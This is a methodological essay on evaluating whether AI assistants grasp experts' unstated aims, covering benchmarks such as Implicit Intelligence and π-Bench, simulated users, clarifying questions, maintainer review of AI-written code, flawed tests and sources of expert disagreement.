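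Before using the task, the evaluator should check whether anything in it reveals the unstated requirements. A column called "benefits_do_not_use" would, and so would an error message when the assistant opens that column. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter told the model that drafted their scenarios to use neutral names and to let wrong actions succeed without a warning. The evaluator should also try the task with every requirement stated, and ask one of the expert's colleagues to attempt it. If nobody can pass even then, the task or one of its checks is probably broken.

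### Implicit Intelligence

The 205 scenarios in *Implicit Intelligence* take place on an iPhone simulated by the language model Claude Opus 4.5. The model works from a text file that lists the apps and settings, what each action does, and some rules hidden from the agent. It reports the outcome of every action the agent takes. The agent gets up to 50 actions and can't ask the user anything. Another model, GPT-5.2, then compares the agent's actions and the final state of the phone with a list of conditions.

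In one scenario, a user asks the agent to connect a colleague's AirPods so the two of them can listen to a podcast with one earbud each. The phone is set to play separate left and right channels, so each listener could miss part of the sound. The balance is also set 85% of the way to the right, so whoever wears the left earbud would hear very little. The user mentions neither setting, but the agent can look up both.

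To pass, the agent has to connect the colleague's AirPods, combine the channels, centre the balance and leave the podcast playing. Combining the channels pauses the podcast, so the agent has to restart it. GPT-5 did all this in eight steps, reading the audio settings before it changed them. An agent that only connected the AirPods would have done what the user literally asked but met two of the four conditions.

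Sirdeshmukh and Wetter report both the share of conditions met and the share of scenarios in which the agent met every condition. In February 2026 the leading model, GPT-5.2 Pro, met 72.7% of the conditions on average but met every condition in only 48.3% of the scenarios. The share of scenarios is the more useful measure when a single unmet condition makes the work unusable.

Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first on Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's leaderboard, dated 10 March 2026, at 53.2% (± 6.6 points). Newer models didn't always score higher. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 45.9% at its higher reasoning setting, and GPT-5.4 scored 27.3%, below GPT-5's 44.9%. Small differences between scores deserve little weight, because DeepSeek-R1 scored 22.4% in the paper and 34.6% on the leaderboard. The leaderboard doesn't include models from late 2026.

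Sirdeshmukh and Wetter selected the scenarios for difficulty, so these scores don't show how often agents miss unstated requirements in everyday use. One language model drafted each scenario and another attempted it. Whenever the second model succeeded, the first made the scenario harder. After human review, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed. This is a reasonable way to separate models in a ranking, but easier scenarios would have given every model a higher score.

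### π-Bench

*π-Bench*, by Zhang and colleagues, has 100 tasks for five simulated users: a researcher, a marketer, a law trainee, a pharmacist and a financier. Each user works through 20 sessions in one project folder, so a preference that comes up in one session may matter in a later one. The agent can ask questions and look back at earlier work. The tasks include 524 hidden requirements, which the paper calls hidden intents, and 678 checks on the agent's work.

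GPT-5.4 plays the user and keeps track of the hidden requirements. After each reply, it looks for requirements that the agent has already met and marks them "completed". If the agent has asked a question aimed at a particular requirement, the simulated user answers it and marks the requirement "inferred", a slightly confusing name for something the agent asked about. If the agent has done neither, the user volunteers one requirement and marks it "provided". The session ends once every requirement has a mark and the agent has given its final response. Two scores follow:

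proactivity = (completed + inferred) / all hidden requirements

completion = checks passed / all checks

In one task, the researcher asks for a week's meal plan at 20–30 yuan a meal but leaves seven requirements unstated. The plan should suit someone of the researcher's height, weight and body fat who wants to gain muscle. It should be a table of specific foods that a campus canteen or nearby shop sells, with a fallback for every meal. It should also list the protein, fat and carbohydrate in each meal and the total for each day. In an earlier session about training gear, the researcher had given those measurements and shown a preference for tables and fallback options.

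DeepSeek V3.2 first produced a loose plan based on campus prices. The user then had to supply the body measurements, the daily totals, the figures for each meal and the request for fallbacks. The agent got credit for the other three of the seven requirements, a proactivity score of 43%. Its work eventually passed seven of the eight checks. Claude Opus 4.6 began with a table of specific meals that the researcher could buy nearby. It scored 71% for proactivity and passed every check.

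Nine models took the full test in the May 2026 paper. Four of them show how far the two scores can differ.

| Model | Proactivity | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67.0% | 65.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.5% | 67.6% |
| Seed2.0 Pro | 58.4% | 52.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 43.1% | 61.6% |

Kimi K2.5 finished more of the work than Seed2.0 Pro but left its users to explain much more of what they wanted. An evaluator who measured only completion would miss this. The gap between completion and proactivity was especially wide in five legal tasks about handing over documents and filings, where the nine models averaged 84% for completion and 38% for proactivity. They could usually write the message but seldom asked whether papers were missing or what might delay the handover.

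*π-Bench* also tests whether agents use the history. When the researchers removed the earlier sessions that a task depended on, proactivity fell by 9.5 points on average across three models, while completion fell by only 2.5. The agents had been learning something about their users from those sessions. Without them, the agents could still finish most of the task because the user told them what was missing.

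The simulated user eventually reveals every requirement, so the completion score roughly measures what agents can do once they know the user's aim. Even the best model failed about a third of the checks. Some of these failures may be due to learning the requirements late, but the failure rate suggests that much of the difficulty in these tasks has nothing to do with unstated aims.

### Separating not knowing from not being able

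A *full-information comparison* measures this more directly. The evaluator runs every task twice, once with only the request and once with the recorded aim added to the prompt. Suppose an assistant passes 80 of 100 tasks when the prompt includes the aim and 55 when it doesn't. Then

loss from not knowing the aim = 80 − 55 = 25 points

loss from inability = 100 − 80 = 20 points

Given these figures, a developer should first improve how the assistant finds out what users want. If the scores were 58 and 55, better questions would hardly help. The child-welfare requests in Zhang and Coston's study were near the opposite extreme from this second case, because the newer models seldom failed once the prompt described the intended use.

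It is worth keeping the result for each task as well as the totals, which might break down like this:

| | Passes without the aim | Fails without the aim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes with the aim | 52 | 28 | 80 |
| Fails with the aim | 3 | 17 | 20 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

Stating the aim turned 28 failures into passes and seemed to turn three passes into failures. Those three may be due to chance, since an assistant can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, or the longer prompt may have distracted it. The 95% margin of error on the difference is about 1.96 × √(28 + 3 − 25²/100), or 10 points, so the true loss from leaving the aim unstated could be from 15 to 35 points. Running each task several times would remove some of the chance variation, but only more tasks would show whether the result holds for other requests.

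Each loss has more than one cause. The 20 points labelled "inability" include any tasks with a faulty check and any where the expert forgot to record something the check requires. The 25 points include tasks the assistant failed because it didn't look for requirements it could have found in the files. A third run, in which the assistant can ask the expert questions, helps to divide up the 25 points. If the assistant passes 70 tasks in that run, asking questions recovers 15 of the 25 lost points.

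Dai and colleagues tested whether assistants could identify the task without having the assistants carry it out. They treat a conversation as a partially observable Markov decision process (the POMDP of their title), a standard model of decisions in which the decision-maker can't see everything that matters. Here the assistant can't see the user's intended task. It talks to a simulated user for up to 15 turns. After each turn, in a separate conversation, it ranks 15 candidate tasks, one of which is correct. The score is how often it ranks the correct task first when it decides to start work. Random guessing would score 7%.

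In July 2026, 14 models given the vaguest opening requests averaged 22% on shopping tasks, 28% on professional work and 32% on coding. The shopping results are the most useful here because every model scored between 81% and 88% on those tasks when the instructions were complete. Yet they identified the intended product between 8% (GPT-5.4 nano) and 54% (Qwen3.5-35B) of the time. Dai and colleagues ran the models with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, so the models might do better in ordinary use.

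They also had 50 people play the assistant, with less vague requests for five products. The people found the right product 48% of the time, compared with 37% for the best model, GLM-5.1. The standard errors were 7 and 6 points, so that lead could be due to chance. In a more informative follow-up test, the models read the conversations that people had conducted, and their median success rate rose from 25% to 49.5%. The models could interpret good answers but hadn't asked the questions that would have produced them.

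### Counting clarifying questions

An assistant can discover an unstated aim by asking questions, but each one takes some of the expert's time. *Implicit Intelligence* doesn't allow questions, because many assistants work in the background. *π-Bench* gives an agent as much credit for asking about a requirement as for working it out, so an agent that sent the researcher a questionnaire covering all seven points of the meal plan would score 100% for proactivity. This made little difference in practice, because the models asked about only 8–12% of the hidden requirements, but training an assistant to raise its proactivity score might produce one that asks about everything.

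Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Intent into Specifications*, limit the agent's questions instead. Their benchmark, SpecBench, tests whether an agent can turn a vague software idea into a specification that suits the user. The agent can read the user's past conversations and has a fixed number of rounds for questions. Wang and colleagues found that existing agents either started building too soon or used up their questions by asking about every open choice. The researchers' own agent, Buddy, first tries the options on simulated users, then asks the real user about whatever is still uncertain.

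An assistant can pack five questions into one sentence, so *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, instructs its automated judge to count the pieces of information the agent asks for. A piece is one thing that the user has to decide or supply. A choice between options is one piece, however many options there are, and a repeated question counts again. The judge then matches each piece to the list of things that the agent could not have known without asking.

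Suppose an assistant asks the child-welfare statistician which is worse, a missed child or an unnecessary visit, whether any fields are off limits, and whether to use ordinary or penalised regression. Later it asks about the fields again. Only the first of these four questions was necessary, because the agency's policy covers the fields and the statistician has no view on the type of regression. The assistant also needed to ask whether the statistician would have to explain the model to a lawyer, but it didn't. So one of its four questions was necessary, and it asked one of the two necessary questions. An evaluator should report both figures, because an assistant can improve the first by asking fewer questions and the second by asking more.

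A count still leaves open how much a question should cost. Dai and colleagues combine accuracy and length in one score,

reward = 1.5 × r − 0.02 × T

where T is the number of turns and r runs from 0, when the right task is last in the assistant's ranking, to 1, when it is first. With 15 candidates, moving the right task up one place adds 1.5/14, or about 0.107, which pays for five turns. That price may suit a shopper, but a surgeon between operations would set a much higher one.

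For an expert, it makes more sense to measure the value of a clarifying question in minutes. If an assistant has a 40% chance of misreading the aim and a misread answer wastes half an hour, a question that removes the risk saves 12 minutes on average. The question is worth asking if the expert can answer it in less time than that. The half-hour estimate should account for the chance that the expert doesn't notice the error and acts on it, which could make even a long question worth asking.

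The number of turns alone is a poor guide to quality. In Dai and colleagues' shopping tasks, GPT-5.4 started work after about two turns and was right 13% of the time, while the small model Qwen3.5-9B took more than six turns and was right 16% of the time.

### Simulated users

An expert can't sit through hundreds of test conversations, so most of these benchmarks have a language model answer the assistant's questions instead. The results then depend on how readily that model reveals information. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, November 2026) reports an experiment where this mattered a great deal. Sikes and Sreedharan generated 500 planning problems, such as stacking blocks or routing deliveries, and deleted some of the user's goals from the agent's instructions. The agent could still see the plan the user had in mind, which gave hints about the missing goals.

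No model asked questions on its own. When the researchers told Gemma-4-26B to ask, it named exactly the missing goals in 55% of the block-stacking problems, up from 18%. But the model playing the user often just listed the goals, so some of this improvement may be copying. At other times, the simulated user gave false information.

Asking questions also made some answers worse. Qwen3.5-27B included goals that the user didn't have in about 36% of its answers after asking questions, compared with 11% before. Most tests of hidden requirements miss this mistake because they check only whether the assistant met the real requirements. An evaluator can catch it by adding a twin task in which the obvious guess is wrong. In the twin of the child-welfare task, the agency wants to forecast how many families will come back under its current practice. This requires a model fitted to every past call, so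 an assistant that fits every risk model to untreated cases out of habit will fail.

A simulated user can also be too slow to share information. In one *π-Bench* task, the law trainee asked for a text message about collecting court papers. GPT-5.4 asked for the missing details of the handover and the two checks to make beforehand. The simulated user gave only the time and place, then gave the rest over three more messages. A real trainee would probably have sent everything at once. The agent scored 40% for proactivity, and that low score seems to be partly due to how the simulated user withheld details.

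Dai and colleagues compared their simulated user with real people. Three assistants identified the right product 41% of the time with people and 42% with the simulation. But the people were describing purchases they had already made, so the comparison doesn't cover users who have only a vague idea of what they want. The scores also shifted when the researchers changed how the simulated user's intentions develop during the conversation. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026) is a benchmark for users who express themselves badly or change their minds.

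For expert tasks, the safest method is to script the answers. The expert writes one reply for each hidden requirement, in their own words, and a language model only decides which reply each question should get. If the assistant asks about something the expert has no view on, the reply is "I don't mind". The expert can also answer the questions in person on a few tasks, which shows whether the scripted version makes the assistant look better or worse than it is.

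### Common sense and expert intentions

Most of these tests measure intentions that almost anyone would recognize, not just those of experts. For example, almost anyone would know that two people sharing earbuds both want to hear the podcast. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter deliberately selected for this by requiring reviewers to agree that users in general would share each expectation. This requirement excludes the quirks of individual authors, but also anything that only a specialist would expect. The researchers acknowledge that the scenarios reflect their own perspective and may not represent users from other cultures, age groups or technical backgrounds.

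*IntentGrasp* (Yin, Li and Carenini, 2026) resembles an expert's request even less. It draws on 49 existing text collections to test whether models can identify the intent behind speech, conversation or writing. In May 2026, 20 models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, all scored below 60% on the main set of 12,909 cases and below 25% on a harder set of 470, compared with an estimated 81% for people on the harder set.

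On the harder set, 17 of the 20 models scored below the 15.2% expected from random guessing. A model that understood nothing should do about as well as chance, so something in those cases probably draws models towards wrong answers. Training on similar examples raised scores by more than 20 points, but some of that gain may come from learning how the original collections label intents. A model can also name an intent correctly and then fail to act on it, so the scores are weak evidence of how well an assistant would serve the statistician.

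*π-Bench* comes closest to expert work. Domain experts helped create the five users and supplied the routines behind the tasks. But many of the hidden requirements are personal preferences or formatting choices, and a researcher planning meals isn't using their expertise. These benchmarks are good evidence that assistants miss unstated requirements. But none of them compares experts with other users on the same assistant, so they can't show that experts lose more from this than anyone else.

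An evaluator building a test of expert intentions should take the requirements from practising experts' locked records of real tasks, then find out which of them depend on expertise. One way is to give the request and the files to ten of the expert's peers and ten capable outsiders, and ask both groups what a good answer must do. The example results below use invented figures and include one requirement that the statistician thought too obvious to record.

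| Requirement | Outsiders who name it | Peers who name it | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't overwrite the original call records | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | Common sense |
| Estimate the risk if nobody steps in | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 | Expert knowledge |
| Code and a page of notes | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 | One person's preference |

The outsiders can read the supervisors' memo too, but most of them don't infer from "we will use this to screen out calls" that the model must not learn from children who got help. A requirement of this kind tests whether an assistant can work out what an expert would take for granted. The requirement in the third row tests memory and the ability to ask, because even another statistician couldn't guess it. All three kinds are worth testing, but an evaluator who adds their scores together could report progress on inferring experts' intentions when the assistant has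 only become more careful with files. Groups of ten can reveal only large differences, so borderline requirements need more people or a category of their own.

The expert who wrote the record should also read some of the answers that pass every check, without knowing that they passed. If the expert rejects any of them, the record or the checks are missing something.

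## Having experts judge finished work

An expert who reads finished work can reject it for a reason the prepared checks don't cover. But experts also reject good work and accept bad work, so an evaluator who relies on their verdicts has to find out how often they do. The evaluator also has to separate cases where the assistant misunderstood the user's aim from cases where it understood the aim but got the work wrong.

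### What software maintainers would accept

Anyone can propose a change to an open-source software project, and the project's *maintainers*, the developers who look after it, decide whether to merge the change into the official version. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, used this process to check a popular coding benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark consists of 500 real problem reports from open-source Python projects. An AI agent reads a report and the code as it stood at the time, then writes a change. The change passes if it satisfies tests that the agent can't see.

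Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes. Two of the maintainers work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx, and one on the testing tool pytest. The changes came from five models, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and all but 31 had passed the benchmark's tests. For each change, the maintainers decided whether to merge it or ask for more work, gave their main reason, and estimated how close it was to being mergeable.

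On average, the models passed the tests 34.9 percentage points more often than the maintainers would have merged their work. Part of that gap is not specific to AI, because maintainers also reject some human work. To account for this, METR mixed in 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already merged. The maintainers knew that some of the changes came from people, but not that these had already been through review. They accepted only 68% of these 47. After METR corrected for this, the gap was 24.2 points (standard error 2.7).

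### Working through the correction

The correction divides each pass rate by the rate for the merged human changes. Those changes all pass the tests, so the models' test score A stays the same, while their merge rate M becomes M / 0.68. The two published gaps are enough to recover the averages behind them:

A − M = 34.9

A − M / 0.68 = 24.2

Subtracting one equation from the other gives M / 0.68 − M = 10.7, so M is about 22.7 and A is about 57.6. Out of 100 problems, the average model passed the tests on about 58, and the maintainers would have merged its change on about 23, or 33 after the correction. With the corrected figure, about 42% of the changes that passed the tests were unacceptable, which METR describes as "roughly half".

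Dividing by 0.68 gives the right answer if maintainers accept 68% of good changes, whoever wrote them, and never accept a bad one. They probably do accept some bad ones. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged changes in which coding agents had tried to make software faster. Nine of them brought no significant gain or slowed the software down. Suppose the maintainers in the merge study accepted 10% of the bad changes that had passed the tests. They merged 39.4% of all the test-passing changes, so the share g of good ones satisfies

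0.394 = 0.68g + 0.10(1 − g)

and g is 51% instead of 58%. An evaluator can measure this kind of mistake directly by mixing in some work with known faults.

The 68% is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 changes. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the corrected gap between about 16 and 29 points. The published standard error doesn't include this uncertainty. The gap is substantial at either end of that range, but the estimate is too imprecise for the decimal place to mean much.

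Existing human work is a convenient baseline, although a maintainer may recognise it. New human work is getting harder to obtain. In a separate experiment on developers' productivity, METR (2026) found that developers increasingly declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The developers who still agree may not be typical.

### One attempt or several rounds

The human changes also had an advantage because contributors usually revise their work in response to maintainers' comments, while each agent had only one attempt. For this reason, METR doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of passing review, and it expects that better prompting could solve many of the remaining problems.

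The maintainers' progress estimates give some idea of how much a round of feedback might help. If changes they rated as more than 80% of the way to mergeable count as successes, the uncorrected gap shrinks from 34.9 points to 23.8. So for every 100 problems, the maintainers would have sent back about 11 changes that they considered nearly finished.

In a study of unstated aims, an evaluator should keep the first attempt separate from later rounds, because the first attempt shows what the assistant worked out for itself. A comment such as "we never add a new library for something this small" states the requirement, so a good second attempt shows only that the assistant can follow it. Later rounds are still worth running because they measure how much of the expert's time it takes to correct a misreading. An assistant whose work is acceptable 80% of the time after three rounds of comments may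 suit a busy expert less than one whose work is acceptable 70% of the time on the first attempt.

### Separating faults from misread answers

The maintainers chose from three main reasons for turning a change down, and only one of them mostly concerns unstated standards.

| Reason | What it covers | Plain fault or unstated standard? |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality | The change has bugs or doesn't solve the reported problem | Mostly plain faults, though some changes may have solved the wrong problem |
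| Breaks other code | The change damages unrelated parts of the project | Plain fault |
| Code quality | The code is too long-winded or ignores the project's standards | Mostly unstated standards |

According to The Decoder's news report on the study, *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, many of the rejections were for functional errors. The 24 points therefore don't measure how often agents misread what maintainers wanted. The reasons for rejection also varied by model. Claude Opus 4 passed more tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers rejected many of the extra passes for poor code quality, so they accepted hardly any more of its work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Anthropic models.

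Asking experts for only one main reason hides some misreadings of the user's aims. If a change contains a bug and also ignores the project's conventions, it counts only as a functional failure, and nobody learns that fixing the bug would not have been enough. Collecting every reason and marking the most serious is better.

"Code quality" is also too broad a label, because it covers both written rules and unwritten conventions. Many projects publish rules for contributors, and *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026) describes a benchmark, SWE-CC, that puts those rules in a file the agent can read. An agent that breaks a written rule needs to read more carefully, while one that breaks an unwritten convention needs to get better at inferring it from the surrounding code, or at asking.

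Studying past rejections would take less effort, but project records seldom give the reasons. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) sorted 600 rejected AI-written changes and found that reviewers had abandoned 38%. Maintainers had called 4% unwanted, and 3% were incorrect. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) could not classify 33% of 353 rejections because there was too little evidence. The low counts for unwanted work could mean that agents rarely misjudge what maintainers want, or that maintainers rarely record it when they do.

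An evaluator who can question the expert should ask whether the problem behind each objection would matter whatever the answer's purpose. If it would, it is a plain fault. If not, the evaluator should ask what sentence in the request would have prevented it. The child-welfare statistician's objections might look like this.

| Objection | Code | Sentence that would have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
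| The program drops every family with an apostrophe in its name. | Plain fault | None |
| It learns from children who got help. | Wrong goal | "I need the risk if we do nothing." |
| It uses the benefit records. | Missed constraint, written in the agency's policy | "Follow the screening policy." |
| I couldn't explain it to a lawyer. | Missed constraint, unwritten | "Keep the model simple enough to explain." |
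| I would have filled in the missing values. | Judgement call | "Fill in missing values." |
| It reads as if an AI wrote it. | Not about the work | None |

The evaluator can check whether each sentence appears in the locked record of the expert's aim. If it doesn't, the expert either forgot it or thought of it while reading the answer, and the objection belongs in a separate count. The evaluator can then find out whether the sentence would have helped by running a full-information comparison with only that sentence added to the request.

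### Hiding who did the work

Some maintainers object to work because it seems to come from AI. "Looks AI to me" is one of the reasons for closing a proposed change in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026). In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), reviewers rated how willing they would be to accept code that had passed the automated checks, without further explanation. When the change only tidied up existing code, 146 reviewers rated the AI-written version lower than the human one and 21 rated it higher. For added tests, 81 rated the AI version lower and 39 rated it higher. There was no sign that experience with code review made a difference. Reviewers may behave differently with real code in front of them, but these answers are a good reason to hide the source.

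In the merge study, METR did not tell the maintainers who had written each change, although they may have guessed from the style. METR also removed leftover debugging files, and it asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests because nobody had told the agents to write any. An evaluator should be careful not to remove the notes that come with an answer, because they may warn of a problem that the code doesn't fix, and the expert would normally see them.

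### When the test is wrong

Tests can also fail good work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 of the benchmark's problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems.

In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one set of tests requires a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the problem report, so a working solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the report didn't mention. One of these problems came from a human change that dealt with three separate reports, and its tests cover all three even though the agent sees only one.

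Requirements like these break the rule that an assistant must be able to discover what a task demands, so failing them isn't evidence that it misread the user's aim. Passing them can also mislead, because a model that saw the answer in training can look as if it inferred an unstated requirement. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required an option that the report didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the option from the software's release notes.

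This affects the merge study because METR assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. The 31 failing changes in its sample, which covered 27 problems, served as a check on this assumption. On one of those problems, a change worth merging had failed the tests. At that rate, the corrected gap would shrink by about 2 points. But one case in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%, which would shrink the gap by about 12 points.

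The review concentrated on problems that a model often failed, so the 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. The flawed problems it found make up about 16% of all 500. Epoch AI, a research institute, had earlier put the share of flawed problems at 5–10%.

OpenAI first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some have tests that are too lenient rather than too strict, so an incomplete solution passes. Five engineers reviewed each suspect task, and lenient tests were the flaw they named most often in 9.4% of all the tasks. A review led by AI agents put the share at 4.1%. Experts should therefore judge a sample of the work that failed the tests as well as the work that passed, because looking only at passing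 work can show where the tests are too lenient but not where they are too strict.

### Judges who know the aim

The person who asked for the work is the best judge of whether it does what they wanted, but they may adopt the answer's aim as their own, as the analysts in Anthropic's trial did. Another expert in the field has less reason to defend the work and is easier to keep blind, but knows the requester's aim only from the record. The maintainers in the merge study were between these two cases, because they knew their project's standards, but the problems were old and they no longer needed the solutions.

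Two other studies show what is lost when participants work toward an aim that isn't their own. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals at a technology company think aloud while they worked on a real hiring assessment for data scientists. Everyone had 30 minutes and the same AI coding agent. The task was to predict which employees would leave, but the data didn't record who had left, so each participant needed a stand-in for the missing outcome. Without guidance, the agent built the stand-in from the same columns it then used to make predictions, so the resulting accuracy of 90% or more was meaningless. Of the 15 participants who produced a model, 11 had this fault in theirs, and none of the 11 noticed it.

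Two researchers scored the results for completeness and validity. The eight participants who rated their own expertise highest produced work that was about 15 points less complete than that of the other 12, but slightly more valid (59% against 50%). One expert data scientist could explain everything about the analysis but had finished only an eighth of what the brief required. A judge who saw only the file would call that a failure. While working, however, this person said they were choosing the simplest approach so they could keep track of what was going on. Asked what they would do with more time, they described building "a mental map" to help them come up with ideas.

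Thinking aloud is a good way to reveal what people are after while they work. But the brief set the aim, and the assessment normally allowed several days, so the study can't show whether the agent misread what these experts would have wanted from a task of their own. The study also had no human-only version of the main task for comparison. The graders started from a language model's scores and changed only 15 of 160, so those scores may have influenced them. Ma and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses for larger studies to test.

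*Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with much stronger controls. The researchers gave 90 of 133 patent lawyers, chosen at random, an AI drafting tool for three months, while the other 43 worked without it. *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), a Korean summary of the paper, describes the scoring. The lawyers drafted patents for fictional inventions after about 10 days and again after about 90. Six attorneys from an outside firm marked the drafts without knowing who had used AI. Two of them scored each draft from 1 to 5 on enforceability, accuracy, strategic ambiguity, completeness and clarity.

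Lawyers with the tool scored 0.34 standard deviations higher in the first round and 0.38 higher in the second. The smaller gain is like moving up about 10 places in a group of 100. About a quarter of the lawyers had dropped out by the second draft, but in similar proportions in both groups. The two attorneys' scores for the same draft were only moderately correlated (0.47 to 0.59). Google made the tool, conducted the study and paid its direct costs (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*).

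This is good evidence that the tool improved drafts by the standards of the profession, but it contains almost nothing about a client's aim, because the inventors were fictional. "Strategic ambiguity", for example, rewards broad, flexible claims. Many clients want those, but one who needs a patent quickly may prefer narrow claims, which are easier to get approved, and the attorneys couldn't know which the client wanted. Any misreading by the tool that the lawyers caught and corrected before handing in a draft would have taken them time without lowering the score.

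The trial's registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), also describes a planned second part that would come closer to the client's aim. Google's own patent lawyers would score real drafts that the firms had written for Google, without knowing which ones had involved AI. They would be judging work that their employer had asked for and would have to use. But they would score it on the same five general criteria, and a record of what Google wanted from each patent would be more informative.

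| | Merge study | Think-aloud study | Patent trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the aim | A real project | A hiring brief | An invented inventor |
| Judges | Four maintainers | Two researchers | Six outside attorneys |
| Judges knew which work involved AI | No, but could guess | Yes, all of it did | No |
| Chances to revise | None | Any number in 30 minutes | Any number before handing in |
| Human baseline | 47 merged changes | None for the main task | 43 lawyers without the tool |

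### A checklist for a small study

1. Ask each expert for about ten real tasks, with the request as typed and the recorded aim already locked.
2. Have the expert who set the task judge whether the answer serves the aim. Give a second expert the record and ask them to look for faults.
3. Add human work that an expert once accepted. Fifty pieces give the acceptance rate to within about 13 points, and it takes about 170 to get within 7.
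4. Plant a known fault in roughly one piece in ten.
5. Keep answers to the same task apart, and vary the order. The merge study did this by reviewing in waves, with each problem at most once per wave, and found no sign that earlier reviews affected later ones.
6. Collect the verdict and all the reasons on the first attempt before anyone gives feedback. If there are further rounds, log the expert's minutes.
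7. Decide in advance how small a gap is worth detecting, because this determines how many experts the study needs.

For the last step, suppose the study compares two assistants and each expert judges both answers to every task. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of d at the usual 5% significance level, the study needs roughly

number of tasks = 7.85 × D × (1 + (m − 1)ρ) / d²

where D is the share of tasks on which one answer is acceptable and the other isn't, m is the number of tasks per expert, and ρ measures how similar the results are within one expert's tasks, from 0 (no more than between experts) to 1 (identical). The table assumes that D is 0.4 and ρ is 0.2, which a pilot should check.

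| Gap to detect | Experts needed with 5 tasks each | With 10 tasks each | With 20 tasks each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 114 | 88 | 76 |
| 20 points | 29 | 22 | 19 |
| 30 points | 13 | 10 | 9 |

The formula slightly underestimates how many experts are needed when groups are small, so it is safer to add two to each figure. Extra tasks help much less than extra experts. For a gap of 20 points, going from 10 to 20 tasks per expert nearly doubles the total work but reduces the number of experts needed by only three.

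The merge study shows why the number of experts matters. Its corrected gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. The standard error of 2.7 assumes that every change is independent, which is reasonable for a statement about these projects and these four maintainers. Treating the three projects as a sample of all projects gives an average gap of 28 points with a margin of error of about 33. Adding a dozen projects would have greatly narrowed that margin, which hundreds more changes from the same maintainers would hardly have affected.

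## Interpreting disagreement between experts

Experts often disagree about the same work. The maintainers in the merge study rejected about a third of the human changes that their own projects had already accepted, and the attorneys in the patent trial agreed only moderately about the same draft. Many such disagreements have a more ordinary explanation than different aims, and an evaluator who doesn't check for such an explanation may report differences in aims that don't exist.

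### Four causes of a split verdict

Suppose five statisticians judge an answer to the child-welfare request, and three accept it and two reject it. They could disagree for any of these reasons.

| Cause | What might have happened | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A slip | One statistician misread a column heading and thought the model used benefit records. | A second look |
| An unclear request or criterion | Nobody told the statisticians what the score was for, and some assumed it was a forecast of caseloads. | The missing information |
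| A hard case | All five want the risk if nobody steps in, but the data can't show whether staff acted on something unrecorded. | Better evidence, if there is any |
| Different aims | One would accept many unnecessary visits to avoid missing a child, and another would not. | Nothing, because both verdicts are sound |

Only the disagreement about visits shows that the experts have different aims. If they disagreed because nobody told them the purpose of the score, the task left out information, and they might agree completely once they knew it.

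Researchers who study data labelling divide up the causes of disagreement in similar ways. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications and interviewed 10 people who had labelled data. They distinguish error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the identity of the person labelling, and argue that each needs a different remedy even when the resulting labels look the same. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of the field, describes an earlier scheme by Sandri and colleagues that lists sloppy work, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity. They found that subjectivity was the main cause when people labelled offensive language. That may not hold for expert work, where more of the questions have a right answer.

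### What a majority vote leaves out

When experts disagree, evaluators usually treat the majority verdict as correct. This works well when the disagreement comes from slips. If three experts share a standard and each slips on 10% of answers independently, the majority is wrong on only 2.8%. When experts have different aims, however, the majority vote consistently overrules those whose aims are less common.

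*Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) made the classic case against assuming that each example has a single correct label. Aroyo and Welty asked people which relation a sentence expressed between two medical terms. Everyone agreed about a sentence that called antibiotics the first treatment for typhus. People disagreed about a sentence saying that the Allies used DDT during the war to kill the insects that spread typhus, when antibiotics were in short supply. The second sentence only implies that antibiotics treat typhus, and a majority label would hide that vagueness.

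Medical experts agreed on only 30% of the sentences in that work. They were also much more likely than other people to mark a relation that they knew to be true but that the sentence didn't express. An expert judging an assistant's answer could similarly fill a gap in the explanation from their own knowledge without noticing.

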